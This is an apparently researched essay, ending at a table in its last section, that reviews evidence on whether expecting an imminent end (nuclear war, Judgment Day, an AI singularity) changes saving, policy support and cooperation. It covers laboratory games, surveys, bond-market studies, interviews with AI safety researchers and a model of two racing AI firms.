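The players in these experiments knew how their games would end, whereas the date of a singularity is uncertain and disputed, so the games with the die are the better comparison for most believers. Backward induction also depends on everyone sharing the same end date. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible in a game of limited length if the number of rounds is very slightly short of common knowledge. *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, by Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, found that laboratory players' beliefs about a partner's next move were generally accurate, and that players expected play to develop differently depending on whether the game had a known end. A government guessing a rival's private AI timeline has much less information.

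The students also played as individuals, whereas companies and governments decide in groups. Kagel and McGee found that in games with a known ending, teams of two defected earlier than individuals and their cooperation unravelled faster, though it did not disappear. People who plan for a state or a laboratory may therefore respond more strongly to a short horizon than the students did.

The stakes in these experiments were tiny, and nothing followed the game. An expected singularity could therefore affect cooperation less than the end of a laboratory game does if relationships partly survive it, or much more if it lets some people lock in power permanently. A larger payoff for defecting did reduce cooperation at New York University, but none of these experiments offered a prize comparable to permanent power.

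Given those limits, the estimates from Dal Bó and Fréchette's review can give a rough idea of the size of the effect. The table applies them to a game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It assumes a player who sees an even chance of the transition within three years, has a yearly discount factor of 0.95, and expects all dealings to end at the transition. It treats valuing the future less as equivalent to a lower chance of another round.

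| Time before the other side can respond | First-game cooperation, without and with the belief | Fifteenth-game cooperation, without and with the belief |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 60% and 60% | 81% and 80% |
| One year | 59% and 56% | 79% and 64% |
| Five years | 56% and 47% | 66% and 23% |

Most everyday dealings fall in the top row, where the belief makes almost no difference. Restraint between rivals is much more at risk, particularly when a breach can stay hidden for a year or more and the rivals' leaders have thought hard about how such games end.

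The prisoner's dilemma experiments are weak evidence about slow institutions, because nobody in them pays now for a benefit that arrives years later. Experiments in which groups pay into a common fund are somewhat closer. In one by Lugovskyy and colleagues, people contributed no more when the ending was random than when they knew the last round, although contributions fell more sharply in the games with a known ending. The expected ending may therefore affect contributions to shared goods less than it affects cooperation between two rivals. But players in such games get their share of the fund after every round, while a new treaty body might produce nothing useful for five years.

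## How fear of nuclear war and belief in the end times have changed behaviour

Players in a laboratory game lose a few dollars at most when it ends, whereas many people during the Cold War thought they might soon lose everything. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) reports that at the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher. Researchers have looked for signs that such beliefs change behaviour, mostly by studying saving. People can save without a partner, so these studies can show whether people act as if they have little time left, but not whether they still cooperate.

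### Saving and the fear of nuclear war

Someone who believes each coming decade carries a 50% chance of a fatal nuclear war would expect only a one-in-eight chance of being alive in thirty years, which is a good reason to spend more now and save less. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, tested whether Americans had done so by adding the Doomsday Clock to a standard equation for the postwar saving rate. The editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set the clock closer to midnight when they think nuclear war is more likely. Slemrod also tried an index of press coverage of nuclear war. Private saving was lower when the threat seemed greater, and the effect was large.

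Slemrod did not consider this conclusive. The clock reflects the opinions of a few editors, who seldom move it, and other things that affect saving may have changed when it moved.

Comparing countries over the same few years avoids some of that problem. Slemrod (1988), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, used Gallup polls from twenty rich countries that asked people to rate the chance of a world war within ten years on a scale from 0 to 10. He compared the share who put it at 50% or more with average private saving between 1981 and 1984. He controlled for income growth, the shares of old and young people, the generosity of public pensions, and how many older men still worked. Where the share expecting war was 10 percentage points higher, the saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower. The published version, Slemrod (1990), covers nineteen countries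 and has the same estimate.

| Version of the 1988 comparison | Change in saving rate for a 10-point rise in fear | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | −2.5 points | Yes |
| With controls | −4.1 points | Yes |
| With controls, leaving out the United States | −4.3 points | Yes |
| With controls, counting every country equally | −2.2 points | No |

The main estimate gives larger countries more weight. The result holds when the United States, the most fearful country and one of the lowest savers, is excluded, but not when all countries, from Luxembourg to Japan, are weighted equally. Sweden saved about as little as the United States (9.5% against 9.6%), although only 30% of Swedes expected war, compared with 55% of Americans. Twenty countries are also very few for an equation with six explanatory variables.

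The effect also looks too large. If only the extra 10% of people changed their behaviour, each would have to cut their saving by 41% of their income, when the average country saved about 15%. Fear may have risen among everyone else too, but their fear would have to account for most of the effect. Between 1983 and 1989, the share of Americans expecting war fell from 52% to 29%. On Slemrod's estimate, this should have raised American private saving by about 9 points, but the personal saving rate fell. Something else could have pushed it down, but it is hard to see what would hide an effect of that size.

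Slemrod reports that Bruce Russett and Miles Lackey found no consistent link between fear of nuclear war and saving at the national level in several advanced countries. They also looked at individuals in an American election survey, which avoids the differences between countries, and found that among people who saved anything, the more fearful saved less. According to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, nobody had designed a survey to test whether this fear reduces saving.

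Russett and Slemrod then analysed telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who feared nuclear war more were less likely to be adding to their savings rather than drawing them down. They also reported less favourable changes in their saving and planned to save less in future. These links remained after controls for demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. The psychological controls matter most, because a generally gloomy person might both expect war and see little point in saving. But the controls cannot rule out every such trait, because fear was not randomly assigned.

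Fear of war therefore probably reduced saving somewhat. The effect is in the same direction in most of the tests, including the one with the best controls, but the 4.1-point figure is an unreliable estimate of its size.

### Money before and after 21 May 2011

Harold Camping, a Christian radio host in California, taught that on 21 May 2011 God would take the saved up to heaven. Everyone else would suffer for five months, until God destroyed the world. Money would be useless to everyone after 21 May, so followers who sincerely believed this should have wanted to receive any payment before then.

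Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, tested this with 23 of Camping's followers outside his Bible study on 8 and 15 May. They compared them with 29 Seventh-day Adventists in San Francisco, who also believe Christ will return soon but reject attempts to predict the date.

Each person marked which sums, up to $500 and payable in four weeks, they would prefer to $5 immediately. The researchers tossed coins to decide whether the choices would count and, if so, drew one of the sums from a bag. People who had marked that sum received it four weeks later and the others got $5 at once, so nobody could gain by misstating their preferences.

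The median Adventist was willing to give up $5 immediately for $7 later. Nearly all the followers preferred the $5 to any later sum, even $500, and only one accepted as little as $200. Augenblick and colleagues calculate that a typical follower was at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy, assuming that the followers were otherwise as patient as the Adventists. Increasing the chance that the choice would count, from 6% to 50%, made no visible difference.

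The Adventists' answers make it unlikely that the followers misunderstood the offer or doubted that the researchers would pay. But the sample was tiny, and about half the people who read the consent form declined to take part. Followers who turned down $500 might also have hesitated to turn down $500,000.

On average, the Adventists thought there was about a 40% chance that Judgment Day would come in their lifetime, yet they asked for an ordinary premium to wait four weeks. They had no reason to ask for more, since a 40% chance over thirty years is only about 0.14% a month. A decision about next month changes completely if you believe the end will come next Saturday, but barely changes if you believe it will come sometime in your lifetime. Most short AI timelines lie between these extremes.

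Some followers did not go back to ordinary planning when 21 May passed. On an online forum, they kept moving the deadline by a day or less, once to allow for daylight saving time, until Camping announced on 23 May that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place.

### Support for action on climate change

Climate policy is closer to the problem of slow institutions, because people pay now for shared benefits that mostly arrive decades later. In *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, Barker and Bearce (2013) argue that Americans who believe in the end times resist such policies because they expect the world to have less time left. Their data came from a 2007 national election survey, according to HuffPost's *Climate Change Study*. People rated their support for government action against global warming on a four-point scale. They were also asked whether they believed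 that Jesus would return to Earth "someday", and 56% said yes.

Believers were over 12 percentage points less likely to agree strongly that the government should act, and over 10 points more likely to disagree. These estimates control for political ideology, demographics, belief in the authority of the Bible and scepticism about climate change. If these estimates are right and 56% of people are believers, the belief lowers strong support in the population by about 7 points.

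Party and religiosity could explain some of this. Among Republicans, 75% held the belief, and controlling for ideology may not account for everything else Republicans have in common. In *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?* (Religion & Liberty Online), Joe Carter objects that the return of Christ has been in the Nicene Creed since 381, so the question counts almost every orthodox Christian as an end-times believer. The question may therefore measure traditional Christianity more than beliefs about how long the world will last.

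The climate question was also poorly worded, because it asked people to agree at once that global warming is a problem, that the government should deal with it immediately, and that the alternative is catastrophe. In Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?*, a researcher who spent 14 months interviewing conservative Christians points out that many of them distrust government in general. Others thought scientists were predicting the end of the world, which they considered a matter for the Bible. People in either group could have disagreed with the statement without caring any less about the future.

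The survey's worst problem as evidence about timelines is the word "someday", which covers people who expect Christ to return in two thousand years and so have no shorter horizon than most atheists. In interviews, the researcher did find some apathy, but only among people who were passionate about the end times. At a Pentecostal church where the pastor had just preached on signs of the last days, one woman said that money spent on research was wasted because nothing could stop what was coming. People who expected Christ's return but did not think they were living in the last days mostly rejected that reasoning. They kept bank accounts and sent their children to college. The interviews fit the horizon argument better than the survey does, although they come from nine focus groups.

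In a newer survey, *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) asked 1,409 Americans directly about timing and got a very different answer. About a third expected the world to end in their lifetime. Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that each person considered one type of global risk, such as nuclear war, pandemics or unregulated AI. Those who thought the end was close were more likely than others to support extreme action against the risk, including spending a huge share of the national budget. Those who expected God to bring about the end were less likely to support such action. Both patterns remained after the researchers controlled for conservatism, neuroticism and religious fundamentalism.

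The expected cause of the end may therefore matter as much as its date. Barker and Bearce asked about an end that no policy could prevent. Someone who thinks human decisions will determine how AI turns out has more reason to want the government to act. But wanting extreme action is different from wanting to cooperate, and one of the measures in the survey was martial law. Respondents also don't have to pay for a large budget when they support it in a questionnaire.

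### Whether people stop following the rules

The best-known account of norms failing near an expected end is Thucydides' description of the plague that struck Athens in 430 BC, which he caught and survived. In his history of the Peloponnesian War, he in effect applied the horizon argument to ordinary morality. He wrote that people spent their money quickly on pleasure because they thought neither it nor they would last. Nobody wanted to work towards an honourable goal they might not live to reach. Fear of the gods and the law no longer restrained people, and criminals did not expect to live long enough to stand trial.

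Historians have reason to doubt that the breakdown was as general as Thucydides suggests. He placed the passage almost immediately after a speech in which Pericles, the city's leading statesman, praises Athenians for obeying the law, so he may have exaggerated the breakdown to sharpen the contrast. No other surviving account from the time confirms his description. His narrative shows Athens still sending out fleets and fining Pericles during the epidemic, which a city without working institutions could hardly have done. He also reports that many people died because they were ashamed to abandon sick friends. These Athenians feared their own deaths, but their city and its courts seemed likely to outlast them.

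An online game offers better data on a shared ending, though with far lower stakes. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) examines the records of 81,174 players in an eleven-week test of the fantasy game ArcheAge. After the test, the company deleted every character and all their property. In the game, killing a member of your own race counts as murder and brings penalties, which would mean little once the characters were gone.

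Murders became more common relative to permitted killings in the last third of the test, but only 334 players committed one in the final two weeks. That is a small number even though most of the 81,174 players had played on fewer than five days. Players who stayed to the end sent more messages and formed more groups on their last day. They did less to improve their characters, completing fewer quests and gaining fewer levels.

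Killing was more typical of players who quit early. Among the actions that players did unusually often on their last day, it ranked sixth for those who left by choice and 48th for those who stayed until the deletion. Perhaps people behave better when everyone faces the end together, but those who stayed probably also liked the game and its players more. They could also expect to meet again, since another test and the full release were still to come. Kang and colleagues doubt that experience of earlier tests made much difference, but the prospect of meeting again seriously limits what the study can show about how people behave when there is no next time.

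### What people expected to survive

Most of Camping's followers had spent a lot of time spreading his warning, although they placed almost no value on money they would receive after 21 May. They expected salvation to matter after that date. The ArcheAge players stopped developing characters that the company was about to delete and spent more time with people they might see again. In both cases, people gave up what the end would destroy but put effort into things that could outlast it. If believers in a singularity do the same, what they expect to survive it may affect their behaviour as much as when they expect it to happen.

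People who feared nuclear war may have saved less because a war would have left little to invest in. Slemrod cites polls in which as many as 60% of Americans rated their chances of surviving a nuclear exchange as poor. Someone who expects AI to make everyone rich may also save less, because they expect to have plenty anyway. But someone who expects the owners of capital to hold power permanently may save more. Research on how AI forecasts affect saving and bond prices has to separate these motives, which the nuclear studies did not need to do.

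None of these studies observed whether rivals kept an agreement or surveyed people about how they would act if a rival might gain permanent power. They therefore provide some support for the horizon argument but cannot test the argument that a larger prize makes cooperation harder. The Europeans of 1914 are a closer comparison for that second argument than Camping's followers, because the Europeans expected to live with the result.

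## How beliefs about AI timelines change what people do

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults different AI forecasts at random. Their experiment is the most direct test of whether a shorter AI timeline changes what people want from their government. Researchers who studied the fear of nuclear war, by contrast, had to compare people who were already more afraid with people who were less so. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises Menon and Zhang's findings.

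### Telling people that AI will arrive soon

Three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A fourth group got no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would take over their own job and other people's, rated how worried they were, and answered questions about policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation and public funding for retraining. Retraining programmes and a basic income are shared institutions, so the answers bear on whether people who expect such AI soon still want to pay for them.

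Shorter timelines did not generally make people more worried about losing work or more supportive of any of the policies. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups, reading a forecast modestly raised concern about unemployment but did not change policy preferences. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), 2060 was the only date that significantly raised worry by itself, perhaps because readers found it more credible.

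The experiment could easily have missed an effect of three or four percentage points. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, which is enough to reliably detect a difference of about 8 points on an evenly split yes-or-no question.

A bigger problem is that reading the forecasts barely changed people's estimates of when automation would happen. If one in ten readers of the 2026 forecast believed it, and believing it raised their support for a basic income by 20 points, average support in the group would rise by only 2 points. The experiment therefore shows that reading a short text about timelines doesn't change policy preferences, but it provides much less evidence about the effects of believing in a short timeline.

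Disbelief is the simpler explanation for why support for retraining didn't rise. Believers might also have been split, with some wanting more retraining and others thinking it was too late, but that would not easily explain why support for a basic income didn't rise either, since a government could start paying one faster than it could retrain a workforce.

It also fits other attempts to change people's minds about AI with a few paragraphs. In Zhang's three earlier experiments on automation, reported in the Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019), warnings about automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found no significant change in AI experts' beliefs after they read short texts on the risks.

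Longer exposure may work better. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) polled 89 people at a Harvard event on the danger from AI. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and they agreed more strongly that the risk should be a global priority. But the audience was unusual because its average estimate was already high before the event, and some people may have raised their answers only because they had just heard the case for worrying.

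*When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a Swedish survey, raises the concern that a public which thinks transformative AI is unlikely may invest too little in safety and governance. That could well be true, but Menon and Zhang's results suggest that publishing a more alarming date for transformative AI would do little to help.

### Promising to sign a petition

People can support a policy in a survey without doing anything for it. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tried to measure something closer to behaviour. Their survey, run in October and November 2024, offered 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy the chance to sign a real petition on Change.org. Some people first read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about how AI and automation would affect the economy. The others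 read no statement.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3.0 points lower |
| Balanced | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No significant change |

Both the pessimistic and the balanced statements made people want more government action, but the pessimistic one did not make them more willing to sign for it, and the balanced one made them less willing. A belief that makes a shared institution seem more valuable may therefore not make people more likely to contribute to it, even when the contribution is only a signature.

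About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign, but only about 3% did. The link came at the end of the survey, which probably reduced the number who signed. Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so the table shows effects on intentions only. About two months later, they surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found that the statements no longer affected policy preferences.

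None of the statements was about a singularity or a date. The study is still a good reason to be careful with surveys that ask people what they would do about AI, since about fourteen people promised to sign for each one who signed.

A newer trial will not fill the gap because it doesn't vary timelines, and its measure of behaviour is whether people opt in to improving their skills, which mostly benefits the learner. Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered the trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, in June. They planned to show 1,500 people videos about whether technology replaces workers or makes them more productive. The registry still listed no results in late October.

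### Why expecting a singularity should raise interest rates

In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that belief in short AI timelines should raise long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation), whether investors expect AI to kill everyone or make everyone rich. People who expect to die soon have little use for savings, and people who expect to be rich would rather spend more now, when an extra dollar is worth more to them.

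A simplified version makes the size of the effect clear. Suppose the value of consumption follows its logarithm, so that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Let g be the expected growth of consumption over the next year, h the chance of extinction in that year, and p the rate at which people discount the future out of ordinary impatience. Lending a dollar costs you its value today. Next year you get back 1 + r dollars, but only if you are alive, and each is worth less because you are richer. You are willing to lend when the two sides balance:

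1 + r = (1 + p)(1 + g)/(1 − h).

With ordinary impatience at 1% a year, the rates come out as follows.

| Expectation | Growth | Yearly chance of extinction | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 2% | 0 | 3.0% |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 0 | 31.3% |
| Moderate danger | 2% | 5% | 8.4% |
| Severe danger | 2% | 20% | 28.8% |

Because real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low in 2023, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were badly underestimating it. They developed the theory in a longer paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

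The extinction risk h lowers the value of future payoffs here, as the hazard rate does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A sharp rise in interest rates could therefore mean that investors as a group had less reason to protect long relationships. But it could equally mean that they expected to be rich, which would reduce the value of later money but not the value of a partner's trust or a court.

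Low interest rates don't show that believers are behaving normally either. Rates depend on everyone who lends and borrows, so a few thousand people in San Francisco could be living as if the world were ending without moving them. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discusses why, as of March, Silicon Valley's growth expectations had still not shown up in interest rates.

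The theory may also be too simple. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI mostly brought new kinds of goods, such as treatments that don't exist yet, people might want to save for them, so interest rates might not rise.

### What bond yields did when new models came out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) looks for investors' reactions to news about AI. It measures how US government bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

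Bond yields fell around AI model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks after a release. The fall usually began two or three weeks before the release, possibly because outside testers already had access to some of the models. To test whether the fall was due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew random dates from the same years 5,000 times. After they corrected for the number of bonds tested, the result was significant for the 15 trading days on either side of a release (p = 0.039), but not for 30 days (p = 0.13).

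They then divided the releases by how forecasts on the site Metaculus changed. Forecasters moved their median date for general AI earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the releases where the date moved earlier. Investors therefore seem to respond to news that shortens AI timelines, but in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues' theory predicts.

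Taken literally, the standard model implies that each release convinced investors either that annual consumption growth would be 0.049 percentage points lower or that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (a disaster or a world of plenty) was 0.098 points lower. Over 30 releases, these reductions add up to about 1.5 points for growth or 2.9 points for the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. It is very hard to believe that three years of rapid progress in AI made investors that much more confident of an ordinary future, and Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations.

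In one alternative, AI makes the economy grow while most workers get poorer. Shareholders take the gains, and people who rely on wages save more in safe bonds, which drives the yield down. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes such a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate still falls to nearly zero. In Ricardo Caballero's more optimistic version, the gains go mainly to wealthy households, which save more of what they get, so demand for bonds rises even if nobody expects to become poorer.

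A third explanation is that faster economic growth improves the government's finances. Tax revenue rises much more than public spending, so the government can repay its debts more easily. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by the economist Hanno Lustig with Howard Kung and James Paron, estimates that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of existing US government debt by $1.3 trillion. If investors fully accounted for this, yields would fall by about 0.7 points, so even a small improvement in the outlook could produce the drops that Andrews and Farboodi found. But the price of insuring against an American default mostly didn't move around the releases, and yields on company bonds also fell, which suggests that better government finances explain the drops only in part, if at all.

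*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) weakens all these explanations. It adds models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed models. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the releases of closed models and rose by about 0.1 points around those of open models. Together, the releases had roughly no effect on yields.

Forecasts of when general AI would arrive moved in much the same way around open and closed model releases, so a change in expected dates cannot explain why yields moved in opposite directions. Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who gains, since a closed model benefits its owner while an open one can benefit any company that uses it. He also found no clear difference between releases that brought the forecast forward and those that pushed it back, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's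 result. However, the sample is small, and in some of his tests the rise in yields around open models is hard to distinguish from the general trend.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) also shows why it matters who gets the gains. It assumes that when transformative AI arrives, each household will control a share of the AI workforce that depends on its wealth. Households therefore compete to become richer than one another beforehand, since a larger share for one leaves less for the rest. Interest rates rise substantially in this model, whereas they fall in Maresca's 2026 model. Since changing who owns what can reverse the result, the bond market is a poor guide to when investors expect a singularity, let alone whether they would keep an agreement in the years before it.

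### Workers who worry about their jobs

Surveys of saving avoid some of these problems because they collect data on individuals. Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026) used a national survey of about 1,300 household heads in *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*, a brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. Employed respondents reported in December 2024 and again in December 2025 whether they expected to save a smaller share of their earnings over the coming year.

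Workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to say yes, after controls for income, demographics and whether their saving had already fallen. This is surprising, because people who expect to lose their income usually have reason to save more while they still can. Chapleau and colleagues suspect some of the worried workers were already short of money.

The affordability results support that explanation. Among workers who weren't worried about AI, those who could no longer afford what they had bought a year earlier were 13 percentage points more likely to expect to save less. When the researchers accounted for affordability, the effect of worrying about AI became slightly smaller and less certain. The estimate is also based on a small group, because only about 10% of respondents in 2025 feared for their own job.

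The result points in the same direction as the nuclear-war studies, but the belief is very different. A nurse can expect her hospital to replace her with software in 2028 and still expect to live to ninety, so she would need her savings more than ever. The survey measures fear for one's job and has no question about a singularity. It also records what people planned to save, which may differ from what they actually saved.

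### The same risk and opposite choices

Journalists looking for people who definitely believe in a short timeline have turned to AI safety researchers. In November 2026, Business Insider asked six of them how they thought about retirement. The table draws on Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* and on Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*, a Swedish account of the same interviews.

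| Researcher | Estimate of the danger from AI | Retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century, unless humanity changes course | Saves as much as possible |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa Research | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Still plans for it |
| Nate Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Over 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Has paid nothing in for about ten years |
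| David Krueger, Evitable | Over 50% chance of extinction, possibly within five years | Spends no time planning for it |
| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more than before |
| Andreas Kirsch, formerly of Google DeepMind | Extinction possible but preventable | Has changed nothing |

Yampolskiy's and Soares's forecasts are nearly the same, although Yampolskiy sounds far more pessimistic. If the yearly risk is constant, a 99.9% chance of extinction within a century and a 50% chance within ten years both imply a risk of about 6.7% a year, which leaves about a one-in-four chance that humanity is still here in twenty years. Soares puts the risk somewhat above 50%, and perhaps neither of them thinks it is constant, but the gap between their forecasts is much too small to explain why one saves all he can and the other saves nothing.

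At that level of risk, a dollar saved for 2046 is worth about a quarter of what it would be worth to someone sure of surviving. This is a good reason to save less, though it doesn't determine how much less. Yampolskiy argues that even a 0.1% chance of survival is enough to justify saving, because he would prefer not to be poor if he survived. He is also fairly well off, so he gives up little by saving. For someone with less to spare, the same forecast could justify spending the money now.

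Gleave worries instead that superintelligence could eliminate many jobs, perhaps including his own, so he wants to own assets before that happens. About half his investments are in broad global share funds, and he also holds shares in companies that supply AI developers with chips and computing power. If AI turns out to matter less than he expects, he will lose money on those shares but still have many years of salary ahead. His reasoning resembles the behaviour of the competing households in Maresca's model.

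Like Soares, Elon Musk sees little reason to save for retirement, but his forecast is the opposite. Geo News' *Elon Musk says AI might make retirement savings obsolete* reports that in January 2026 he advised podcast listeners not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement", because AI and robots would produce more than anyone could need. He was still making the argument in October, according to *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction* (Pavithran, 2026). Dagens PS quotes Olivia Mitchell, a pensions researcher at the Wharton business school, who objects that greater wealth from AI wouldn't guarantee everyone a share. Few people seem ready to follow Musk's advice. In a poll of roughly 200 readers, described in Business Insider's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?*, 6% said they would stop saving because of his prediction. These readers aren't a representative sample, but a 94% majority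 is still some evidence.

A person may stop paying into a pension without having given up on the future. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) describes how Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, avoided his retirement account because he wanted to be able to reach his money in a catastrophe. It also describes how Anton Korinek, an economist who studies AI, and his wife Sharon decided against a college fund for their two children because they expected AI to be smarter than most people and a degree to be pointless by the time the children grew up. The couple were also taking an extra, very expensive holiday. Hendrycks was preparing for a disaster and the Korineks were spending more, but a survey limited to long-term savings accounts would put them in the same category.

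*How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a forum post, notes that people with short timelines have argued both for saving nothing and for saving more than usual. It recommends saving some fraction of the normal amount. That seems sensible for anyone unsure which outcome to expect, and it is roughly what the hazard calculation implies.

### What believers do for other people

Retirement saving mainly affects the saver, but some of the same people have also made choices that cost them money for what they see as everyone's benefit, which is closer to cooperation. Krueger turned down lucrative jobs in the AI industry to work on reducing the danger. Yampolskiy refuses to invest directly in labs that build the most advanced systems, according to the Greek newspaper *Imera*. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that Soares told an interviewer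 he doesn't consider extinction inevitable and does everything he can to prevent it. Joshua Clymer, a student in the Marketplace report, left Columbia University after two years to work on AI safety while he thought it could still make a difference.

The people Business Insider interviewed gave up private rewards and put more into a shared one, even though a simple version of the horizon argument implies that people who expect so little time should care less about shared goods. They probably did so because they expect the shared benefits to arrive before the deadline or to decide what comes after it. But Business Insider chose them because they work on AI safety, so it would not have included someone who drew the opposite lesson from the same forecast and joined a leading laboratory to get rich or powerful before the transition. The interviews show that people who expect a short timeline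 can still act in a public-spirited way, but not how common this is.

Steven Adler's case shows how the belief can make someone want an agreement they doubt others will keep. Adler worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, until November 2024. In a message quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI safety researcher announces their departure over safety concerns* (2025), Adler wondered whether humanity would last long enough for plans for a family or retirement to matter. Adler also complained that rivals who cut corners push even responsible laboratories to go faster. Adler responded by leaving and asking the laboratories to be open about what regulation they need. Employees at several laboratories have since called for a slower pace.

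Almost none of the research on AI beliefs measures cooperation. The signatures on Change.org are the only action towards a shared goal that any of these studies recorded, and nobody can link them to what the signers had read. Before its main experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked respondents to rate whether AI is an opportunity or a risk, and whether their country should work with others on global problems even if that meant giving up some sovereignty. Comparing the two answers could show whether people who fear AI are more willing to support this kind of cooperation. However, neither question mentions when advanced AI might arrive, and respondents could agree without giving anything up themselves.

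A better test would have people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for real money, or pay into a fund whose benefits arrive years later, and compare people who have short AI timelines with people who have long ones. Researchers would probably have to recruit people who already disagree about when a singularity will happen, because a few paragraphs of text hardly change anyone's mind. As in the studies of nuclear fear, any difference between the groups might then have other causes, since people who expect a singularity by 2029 also differ from other people in age, occupation and temperament. Following the same people as their forecasts change would partly solve this problem, and forecasts have changed often enough in the past three years to make such a study possible.

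## Can rivals hold back when a disaster would hit them all?

Hardly anyone has measured how beliefs about AI affect cooperation, so the best evidence on whether a shared danger can stop a race comes from formal models and small-group experiments. In most of them, a player who presses ahead can earn more than its rivals but makes a disaster for everyone more likely. How much this danger restrains players varies between models, largely because their assumptions about what the winner gets differ.

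### Two firms and a moving safety line

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop its AI, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is below full speed. A disaster can't happen while the more capable system stays within the limit of what safety research can handle. Once that system exceeds the limit, a disaster may strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. The firms are racing if both develop at full speed, and pacing if both stay at the safety limit as it rises at speed g.

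Suppose a firm at full speed gains one unit of capability a year. Its profit grows at a rate a with each unit it gains and shrinks at a smaller rate b with each unit its rival gains. The firms discount future profits at a yearly rate r. Above the line, the yearly chance of disaster is λ, which is constant in the simplest case. Both firms start on the line, each with a profit of 1 a year.

1. If both race, profits grow at a − b a year but may end at any moment, so each firm's future is worth 1/(r − (a − b) + λ).
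2. If both pace, profits grow more slowly, at g(a − b), but without danger, so each future is worth 1/(r − g(a − b)).
3. Pacing is therefore better for both when λ > (1 − g)(a − b).

With g = 0.5 and a − b = 0.04, pacing is better once the danger is above 2% a year. Above that level, the firms would choose pacing if they could decide together, but whether they will end up pacing depends on whether either could gain by changing its own plan alone.

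When the danger is below 2%, pacing can't last, because either firm can secure the racing payoff by going at full speed, whatever its rival does. Above 2%, pacing becomes an equilibrium, but racing may still be one too. A firm that slows down while its rival races isn't safer for long, because the rival's system soon becomes the one that could cause the disaster. Only a firm that is ahead can reduce the danger by slowing down. Its rival's progress hurts it either way, so slowing down lowers its profit growth by (1 − g)a. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when λ > (1 − g)a, which is 5% a year if a is 0.10 and b is 0.06. The table uses these figures with r = 0.05.

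| Yearly chance of disaster above the line | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Which can last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 | 50 | Racing |
| 3% | 33 | 25 | Either |
| 6% | 33 | 14 | Pacing |

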